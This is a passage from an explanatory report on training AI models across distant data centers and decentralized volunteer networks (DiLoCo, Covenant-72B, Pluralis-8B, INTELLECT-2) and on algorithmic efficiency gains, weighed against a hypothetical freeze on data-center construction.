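Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 26 seconds. Goodput, the useful share of training time, was 27% for an ordinary synchronous run that stopped for every failure and 58% for one that could drop the failed chips and continue with the rest. It was 88% with the chips divided into eight groups under Decoupled DiLoCo.

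The advantage would be smaller with more reliable hardware. Meta's Muse Wonder runs had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, or one per GPU every 5.4 years. If those interruptions are comparable to the simulated failures, 1.2 million such GPUs would fail about as often as 220,000 of the simulated chips. At about that failure rate, simulated goodput is 80% to 88% for a synchronous run and 96% to 98% for eight groups. Decoupled DiLoCo would then get roughly 10% to 20% more useful training from the same hardware.

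For a developer limited to existing data centers, being able to combine different chips may matter more. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on eight groups of Google's TPU chips from two generations. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and they then added further random delays. When every group had to wait for all the others, goodput was 84%. When the coordinator accepted updates from any single group without waiting, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short waiting period brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

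The method can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In another test, a run had four groups of chips at all times and up to twelve more during periods that covered half of its total computing. With all twelve, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the time it would have taken without them, almost exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give. A synchronous run with the same extra chips took 80%. With only four extra groups, Decoupled DiLoCo took 75%, while the synchronous run was no faster than without them. A company could therefore add chips to a training run at night, when fewer customers use its models, though the gain depends on how many chips are idle.

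### Why more sites can mean a worse model

In most comparisons, researchers keep the total amount of text per step the same and divide it among the sites. With eight sites, each copy of the model trains on only an eighth of the usual text at each step, so its gradients are noisier. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also found that the changes from different copies were almost perpendicular to one another. The average of eight perpendicular changes of equal length is only about a third as long as each one (1 ÷ √8), and the average of sixteen is a quarter as long. An outer optimizer tuned for two sites can therefore make updates that are much too small when there are sixteen.

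The most systematic evidence comes from a 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws (formulas that predict the results of large runs from smaller ones) to DiLoCo. According to a summary by Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo improves predictably as models grow and can match or beat synchronous training that uses the same compute. Its loss rises with more sites and longer intervals between exchanges, but with only a few sites it can slightly outperform synchronous training.

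Better ways of combining the changes reduce this loss. Douillard, Rush and colleagues average the directions and the lengths separately, so that the combined change doesn't shrink as more sites join. This made little difference with eight copies but helped a great deal with sixteen. IsoLoCo, a technique from Horoi and colleagues, keeps a few dominant patterns in the combined changes from outweighing the rest. In tests with up to 128 copies, its advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of copies. It closed much of the gap with synchronous training, but the models tested had at most about a billion parameters.

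Google found almost no loss of quality with a tuned method and eight copies of the model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for synchronous training. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters also did about as well as their synchronous counterparts. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model did worse than the synchronous one on a general knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and much better on a math test (35.4 against 23.8). Differences in both directions suggest that these tests are too noisy to show a small loss.

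Model quality depends on the number of copies that train separately, not the number of buildings. A developer could train synchronously among sites within each region and use DiLoCo between regions. If the reference run were split across 18 to 25 small sites, and fast fiber joined them into four regional groups, DiLoCo would have to combine only four copies. This would still require good links within each region, but not across a whole continent.

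### Runs over long distances

Researchers can measure the loss of quality by training separate copies of a model in one building, but they need a run between distant sites to test the network and software as well. Three such runs in 2026 gave quite different results.

#### Four US regions

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing internet connections. A full set of 16-bit changes to the model's parameters is 192 gigabits and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send. Exchanging that much at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time.

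Google found Decoupled DiLoCo more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The gap is that large because synchronous training works badly over slow links, and the run wasn't necessarily faster than one in a single data center. In simulations of training across eight data centers, Douillard reports that synchronous training needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. The announcement also compares models from Gemma 4, Google's family of freely downloadable models, trained both ways. They averaged 64.1% on benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with conventional training, but the announcement gives no separate score for the 12-billion-parameter model.

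#### The United States and Asia

In November 2026, Core Automation described a training run between sites in the United States and Asia that were 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the model had roughly 32 billion parameters and that the connection carried 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending a full set of 16-bit changes would take about 20 seconds, which would be far too slow at every step but only a minor delay once every hundred steps. The distance adds less than a tenth of a second each way.

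Core Automation reported slightly better results than its baseline. This is plausible, since DiLoCo can match or beat synchronous training when there are few copies of the model. But the company was reporting on its own work, and a small advantage can depend on how much effort went into tuning the baseline.

#### Three supercomputers

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) got a clearly worse model when they trained across three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. Snellius has Nvidia H100s, while the other two use AMD chips. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, and the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps.

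The researchers measured quality by perplexity on text that the model hadn't seen. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among 28 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity was 28.2 for training on Snellius alone, 34.7 for the three-site run, and 37.5 for a run with only LUMI and Snellius. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so loss was about 6% higher with three sites and 9% higher with two than on Snellius alone.

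The three-site run did better than the two-site run, but this doesn't show that adding a third site helped. LUMI and Frontier trained together for the first part and then dropped out, and Snellius finished alone. That last stretch worked much like ordinary training, which probably explains some of the improvement. The central baseline could also have been better, since a higher learning rate (larger steps) brought its perplexity down to 24.5. The researchers don't report whether the distributed runs would have gained as much from the same change.

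The two-site run was also slower, taking almost twenty hours compared with less than six for central training. Each exchange took about 110 seconds, although the model is only 1.4 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and exchanges made up 32% of the total time. Software and file handling probably took up much more of the exchange time than the network did. The length of each exchange hardly changed when the sites trained alone for longer, so exchanges fell to 5.7% of the total time at H = 1,000. But such a long interval would let the copies drift further apart.

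Differences in speed between sites also wasted time. When the sites had equal amounts of work, the faster one sat idle for 75% of each round. Giving it five times as much text per step cut its idle time to 8%. Four times during the three-site run, a site left because its job crashed or ended. The other sites took over its unfinished data, and no text was lost or used twice.

### Why the results differ

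Lorica warns against directly comparing the Core Automation and supercomputer runs because they used different models and methods. The same caution applies to Google's runs, but several differences help explain why Google's models kept up with centrally trained ones and the supercomputer model didn't.

- **Tuning:** Google adjusted its method for training with eight copies and exchanged every fragment once every 24 steps. Palanciyan and colleagues used the standard outer settings from the original DiLoCo work and exchanged changes every 100 steps.
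- **Size and length of training:** Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that DiLoCo does better relative to synchronous training as models grow. The supercomputer model was small and trained on only about 4 billion tokens, with 200 outer updates in all.
- **What the comparison holds equal:** Palanciyan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens and steps, and the same total batch size. They point out that Photon, an earlier project that reported better results from distributed training, took about eight times as many steps as its central baseline.

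Google's results are the best evidence that a developer can avoid most of the quality loss with up to eight copies. They come from the team that invented the method and had the means to tune it. The supercomputer run is closer to what a group could expect if it connected different machines for the first time with standard settings. In another 2025 study, Acker and colleagues also found that DiLoCo performed worse than synchronous training and that later training stages didn't close the gap.

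### Distance from the frontier

All of these runs were far smaller than a frontier training run. The table's training compute estimates come from the formula that uses parameters and tokens. The figures for the last two runs are generous upper limits because they are based on 83 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 2 trillion active parameters to match the reference run's compute.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger the reference run is |
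|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supercomputers | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 70 million |
| Google, eight copies | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 33,000 |
| Google, four US regions | 12 billion | 83 trillion (assumed) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 170 |
| Core Automation | 32 billion | 83 trillion (assumed) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 63 |

The supercomputer run used slightly less compute than GPT-1. Core Automation's run would have used less than GPT-4 even under the generous assumption, and the true figure is probably much lower, because few developers would train a model of that size on so much text.

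DiLoCo's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging, but frontier models differ from the tested ones in more than size. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. Training works best if the experts get similar amounts of work. In DiLoCo, each site can balance the work only within its own copy of the model, which could leave the combined model poorly balanced. Google tested this with models that had up to 3.8 billion active parameters and found no clear harm, but a frontier model could have hundreds of times as many.

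The hardware tests were also small. Google simulated up to 2.4 million chips but ran real experiments on only thousands. A developer that used DiLoCo for the reference run would risk about $1.2 billion of computing time on a method that nobody has publicly tested at that scale. It could reduce the risk by starting with a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would need only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. It could also keep the number of copies small and exchange updates more often than every 100 steps. With an exchange every 24 steps (H = 24), the trillion-parameter model would still need only about 17 gigabits per second.

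## Pooling many small computers over the internet

Decentralized training uses hardware from many independent owners in one training run that no single operator controls. The computers can be rented servers, university clusters or gaming PCs, and they communicate over ordinary internet connections. They are already housed and powered, so a freeze on data center construction would hardly affect them.

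Synchronous training is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI considers the case of training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on connections that upload 60 megabits per second. If every computer held a full copy of the model, each would have to send about 43 terabits of gradients per step, which would take eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years. At the same speed, each gradient exchange would take less than ten minutes only for models with up to about 600 million parameters.

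Exchanging compressed updates every hundred steps or so removes most of this traffic, but pooling small computers has other problems. The parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit form, and a gaming GPU such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take 56 of these GPUs. Owners can also switch off their machines at any time, and some may send in useless or harmful work to collect a reward.

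Mixed hardware and software cause trouble even among cooperative institutions. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one site with two old V100 GPUs, another with a single RTX 4090 and a third with a bank of A100s. If the work is split equally, the fast machines wait for the slow ones, and combining different number formats can introduce unnoticed errors. Many university firewalls also block incoming connections. The researchers trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters across several universities, but they consider these problems unsolved at the scale that broad participation requires. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects good engineering to overcome unreliable hardware and lack of trust, and doubts that slow connections will limit the size of runs any time soon.

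### Splitting a model's layers

A computer that can't hold a whole model can hold a few of its layers. SWARM, a method that Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, divides a model into stages of consecutive layers and has several machines work on each stage. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, built its Agora system on a similar design. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how it processes a piece of text:

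1. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends the text to a machine that holds the first layers.
2. That machine returns its results, and the program passes them to a machine with the next layers, and so on to the last stage.
3. The last stage compares the prediction with the real text and calculates the error.
4. The error signal travels back through the same machines in reverse order, and each one works out how its own layers should change.

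Many such programs run at once to keep every stage busy. Faster machines get more work, and the programs skip any machine that stops responding.

Larger models suffer less from slow connections under this design. If d is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers, then

numbers sent per token between stages = d

parameters per layer ≈ 12 × d²

Computing grows with the number of parameters, so doubling a model's width quadruples the computing but only doubles the traffic between machines. Each unit of computing then needs half as much bandwidth. Putting more layers on each machine also reduces the bandwidth needed per unit of computing. The advantage shrinks if a bigger model has to be cut into more stages, because each extra stage adds another transfer over the internet.

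Wide models still produce a lot of traffic. Pluralis-8B, which the company trained in May and June 2026, has a width of 5,120. A layer's outputs for one 4,096-token piece of text total 671 megabits and take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, while the machines typically needed about a quarter of a second to process the text. Pluralis's Protocol Models technique reduces this traffic by building the model so that every layer's output lies within a small set of shared directions, about 51 in this case. A machine can then send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiver can reconstruct the full output exactly. This restricts what the model can represent, but in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the training loss matched that of a centrally trained model over about 10,000 steps.

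With this compression, machines in the stages open to contributors typically spent about half as long waiting for data as computing. Connections faster than the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Machines with longer signal delays did less work, though they also tended to have weaker GPUs.

The run coped well with machines leaving. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. When a large group left at once, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Machines that held the same layers averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so averaging all the parameters took 400 steps. A new machine had to follow the run for about 500 steps, or seven hours, before its work counted, because the copy it had downloaded was already out of date.

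*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further and gives each block of layers its own training objective, so that machines working on different blocks don't have to wait for each other. In a small test on Wikipedia text, the assembled model's loss was within about 3% of a conventional model's. In simulations of unreliable networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. The method is far from proven for large models.

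### Checking strangers' work

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, let anyone with suitable hardware take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the network filtered out bad contributions:

1. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes on assigned text and uploaded a compressed update.
2. A validator applied some of the updates to the model and measured how much each one reduced the loss on small samples of text.
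3. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more with the other text got a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own.
4. The network averaged up to 20 of the best-scoring updates, after rescaling them so that no unusually large one could dominate.

The scores also determined rewards, which participants received through a blockchain called Bittensor. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used 17 of those updates. The surplus let it replace dropouts quickly, but roughly three in ten updates went unused. The test can also miss a hidden flaw planted by an update that improves the model on ordinary text.

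Pluralis kept more control. Its own machines ran the first and last stages, and only they averaged the parameters. A central service checked that each new participant had adequate hardware and unmodified software, and could remove anyone who misbehaved. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", but they want later versions to work without a central operator.

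### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. Most of the GPU time goes into generating attempts, and machines can do that without communicating with each other. Each attempt is text, so even a long one takes up little space. Much more data has to go to the machines, since each needs a copy of the improved model. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes in 16-bit form and takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second.

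Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this wait. Machines keep generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, until the new one arrives. A central group of computers scores the attempts, runs them through the current model and calculates the next update. Running the attempts through the current model takes some extra computing, but the scattered machines stay busy.

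INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect, was the largest decentralized run of this kind as of December 2025, according to Epoch AI. More than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks, which were used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The software discarded groups of attempts that all scored the same, because they didn't show what worked better. This shifted even more of the work to the scattered machines, which used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

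INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model, so it doesn't show that a network can create a strong model from scratch. Memory also limits which computers can generate attempts, because a 32-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU unless the owner compresses it or splits it across several cards. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralized hardware.

### The largest pretraining runs

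The table compares four pretraining runs conducted over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B are calculated from their parameter and token counts.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | How many times larger the reference run is |
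|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | Approved, up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 17,000 |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | Approved | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 3,500 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | Open, about 24 at once, with up to 20 updates used per round | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 2,100 |
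| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion, 0.5 trillion | Open, about 60 at once, plus Pluralis's own machines | 3.1 × 10²² | Not reported | 32,000 |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of these models by a wide margin. On MMLU it slightly outscored two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 (65.5%) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%), both of which trained on more text. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models had different data and training recipes. LLaMA-2-70B is also almost three years older than Covenant-72B, having come out in 2023.

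Consilience 40B did no better than guessing on MMLU, even though it used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The two models used different data and training methods, so Consilience's score is weak evidence about decentralized training in general. Training over the internet seems to have reduced INTELLECT-1's capability only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from around the same time with similar training compute.

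Pluralis-8B's training loss stayed slightly above that of a centrally trained reference model, which ran for less than half as long. The reference used the same compression and averaging methods, so the gap shows the effect of unreliable machines, not the full effect of training over the internet. The network processed 63% as much text per unit of peak computing speed as a comparable H100 cluster.

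Most of this hardware is rarely found in homes. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to provide at least eight B200 GPUs, and an air-cooled server with eight of them is rated at 14 kilowatts. Pluralis limited contributors mainly to consumer and workstation GPUs, but half of their machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were servers. Much of the capacity these networks pool is probably already in data centers.

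### Whether a network could reach the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training still used about 1,000 times as much compute but was growing more slowly, at fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up around mid-2031.

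The gap has since widened. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 2,100 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which was the largest decentralized pretraining run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. Twentyfold growth from Consilience 40B would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026, twelve times the compute of Covenant-72B. If no such run has finished, growth has fallen well behind the trend, although one big project could restore it. At the old rates, the gap would take another five and a half years to close, which moves the date to mid-2032.

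The networks may also be smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the one behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centers of the time, but the run's published figures imply a much lower speed. An average of 17 participants each processed 11.8 million tokens per round, and a round took about 21 minutes including the exchange. That is 157,000 tokens per second, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At this speed, the reference run would take more than 450 years.

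To finish the reference run in 100 days, the network would need about 29,000 servers with eight B200s each, assuming they worked as efficiently as in the Covenant-72B run. They would draw about 410 megawatts, as much as a large data center, though spread over many places. With contributors like those of Pluralis-8B, the run would need more than a million machines running day and night. Pluralis capped the number of contributors and turned most applicants away, but the applications came from only 612 different internet addresses. All the applicants together would probably have added no more than a few hundred H100-equivalents.

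More participants can also make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that using eight copies of a model instead of one under DiLoCo lowers quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a centralized one. Combining layer splitting with rare exchanges would reduce the number of copies, since many machines could share each one, but nobody has done this near frontier scale.

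Better compression alone wouldn't let a network train a frontier model either. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model with 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training would multiply that by four. Together these would allow a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1/65 the size of the reference run. Closing the remaining gap would require layer splitting or faster connections.

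#### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how much hardware people might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about the size of GPT-4's but a fiftieth the size of the reference run. Bitcoin miners, who work for profit, have built infrastructure worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same investment in AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the size of the reference run.

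Both comparisons probably make decentralized training look more feasible than it is. Protein simulations and mining need very little communication between machines, so their networks can grow without becoming less efficient. Bitcoin's infrastructure shows how much money a reward can attract, but its chips can't train models. A training network would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of GPUs, which AI companies also want. Few owners of expensive GPUs would join a network that paid less than they could earn by renting them out.

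From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold and could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. It still thinks they are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

A construction freeze could change that forecast somewhat. If it held frontier runs at the size of the reference run while decentralized training again grew twentyfold a year, the gap would close in about two and a half years. A broad freeze would also make chips cheaper for owners to install in offices and other small sites. But AI companies would look for ways to use the same chips. They have more money than the networks and could link their existing sites over much better connections.

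### Openness and shared control

The people building these networks see them as a way to keep AI from belonging to a few companies. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in decentralized AI, makes this case in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He argues that companies will eventually stop giving away open models because they are expensive to build and cost almost nothing to copy. In his view, a network that pays its contributors could keep going without a rich sponsor, and no government could seize it the way it could seize a data center.

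Brukhman also points out that decentralized training has been growing four times as fast as frontier training, and he assumes it will eventually catch up. That rate comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, and the largest known runs of 2026 didn't keep up with it. He overstates the size of the Pluralis run as well, describing "thousands" of GPUs when Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributors' machines over the whole run.

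A network can hardly charge for using its finished model if anyone can download it, so releasing the model openly makes it harder to pay contributors. Covenant AI released its model for free and depended on blockchain rewards to attract participants. Pluralis wants to prevent anyone from obtaining the complete model, so that people can use it only through the network and the contributors share the income.

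Splitting the layers helps with this, since each participant sees only one part of the model. But someone could leave and rejoin repeatedly to collect the other parts. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to prevent this by regularly scrambling the connections between stages. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and makes these replacements:

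V → V × T

U → T⁻¹ × U

The two changes cancel out, so the whole model works exactly as before, but a part copied before the change no longer fits one copied afterward. In tests on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% as much text as training a new one. The code and data can still be public, but nobody can download the model, so it is not open in the way Covenant-72B is.

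Openness doesn't require decentralized hardware, either. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs while training on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model has 23 billion active parameters and will train on 18 trillion tokens, for a planned total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute of Covenant-72B. But the project depends on its donor, and decentralized networks are meant to end that kind of dependence. Epoch AI expects these networks to matter mainly as a possible source of large open models that trail the frontier.

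## Getting a better model from the same compute

A developer that can't get more chips can still look for methods that reach the same result with less computing. Effective compute counts both:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better methods since a reference date

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ the year after. The number of H100s needed to reach that result in 100 days will fall from 293,000 to 98,000 and then to 33,000. A developer could also use all 293,000 H100s to repeat the reference run next year with the better methods. That run would have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP relative to today's methods, but both runs would count as 10²⁷ FLOP under a law based on FLOP.

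Researchers call the multiplier a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C). If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a given performance level, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). The gain depends on C because some methods help large runs more than small ones.

### How methods save compute

Lower-precision arithmetic gets more operations per second out of a chip. With 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the reference run could need as few as 147,000 H100s for the same number of FLOP. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so many small parameter changes would be lost to rounding. The software therefore keeps a more precise copy of the parameters and rounds them only for the multiplications. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely this way. Blackwell chips are faster still with 4-bit numbers, which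 can take only 16 values. Precision can't go much lower than that, so the total speedup from 16-bit numbers is roughly a factor of four, and some developers already have the first factor of two.

Mixture-of-experts models save compute by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token, about one-eighteenth in DeepSeek-V3. A model of the same size that used every parameter would be better, so the saving at equal quality is much smaller than 18-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about twofold, based on other researchers' estimates. Mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of memory, because the chips have to hold all the parameters.

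Better data saves compute because a model learns little from spam or from the tenth copy of the same page. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effect of better data with that of better training recipes. They trained models with different combinations of publicly available recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours of work for one H100, so the split could be different at the frontier.

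Most changes to a model's design or optimizer bring small gains. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small model and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. A better optimizer reduced the compute needed by more than most changes did, but by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold reduction rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results.

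Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary text indicates only which token came next. The teacher's output can also include how likely every other token was, or a worked solution to a problem. The student therefore learns more from each example and reaches a given score with less compute. But training the teacher also takes compute, so counting only the student's FLOP overstates the gain. Distillation can produce many good small models from one frontier run with little extra compute, but it is much less useful for training a model stronger than any that exists.

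Reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming without larger pretraining runs. GPT-5, for example, was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, because both came into use within a few months of each other.

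Longer answers shift compute from training to inference. A model with 2 trillion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, so 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning take 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The reference run's 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for 25 billion such answers. Using longer answers for a few thousand hard research problems therefore takes far less compute than training a larger model. But a service with a billion users who each asked for one such answer a day would use as much compute as the reference run in 25 days.

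### How fast methods have improved

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 22,000-fold, which averages about 2.5-fold a year. The study's data ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

Later work mostly suggests slower progress. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so it is easy to credit the methods with gains that came from compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total about tenfold. They also tried to rebuild the total from individual innovations, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs.

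| Evidence | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of published models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| The same, corrected for growing compute | 2012–2023 | about 2,200 | 2.0 |
| Individual innovations, small runs | 2012–2023 | less than 100 | 1.5 at most |
| Recipes and data from different years, small runs | 2019–2025 | 44, if the two gains multiply | 1.9 |

These differences add up quickly. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain comes to 243-fold and a twofold gain to only 32-fold.

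### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues think the results from the small runs and the historical record differ because the most important innovations help large runs more. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that took more training.

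Another such gain came from a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any extra compute for larger models. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that the amount of training text should grow at the same rate as the number of parameters. The two rules give similar results for small runs but increasingly different results as runs grow.

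Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching to transformers contributed 352-fold and rebalancing data and parameters another 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extending the curves a very long way.

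If they are right, a freeze would slow the improvement of methods as well as the growth of compute, because much of the past gain appeared only as runs got larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. He illustrates it with made-up numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.
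2. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
3. It then applies the 2026 methods to a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old size. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that one, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case each measurement includes only a little growth in compute. He has heard rumors of tenfold yearly gains and suspects that companies calculate these gains as in step 2. Only the companies have the data to carry out step 3, and he urges them to publish it.

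A freeze at the size of the reference run would also allow very large runs. Developers could still use any method that works well at 10²⁷ FLOP, and would lose only the gains that first appear above that.

### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI published its own record of pretraining progress in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that the data show competitors where the company stands.

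The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text it hasn't seen (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the company's figures, and the middle column of the table converts them to perplexity.

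| Loss | Perplexity | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

The loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

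This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretrained models improved quickly, but it doesn't show how much more efficient training became. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and GPT-6 Astra's run was almost fifty times the size of GPT-4's. To separate the two causes, we would need to know the training compute of every model and how OpenAI's older methods improve with scale. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP.

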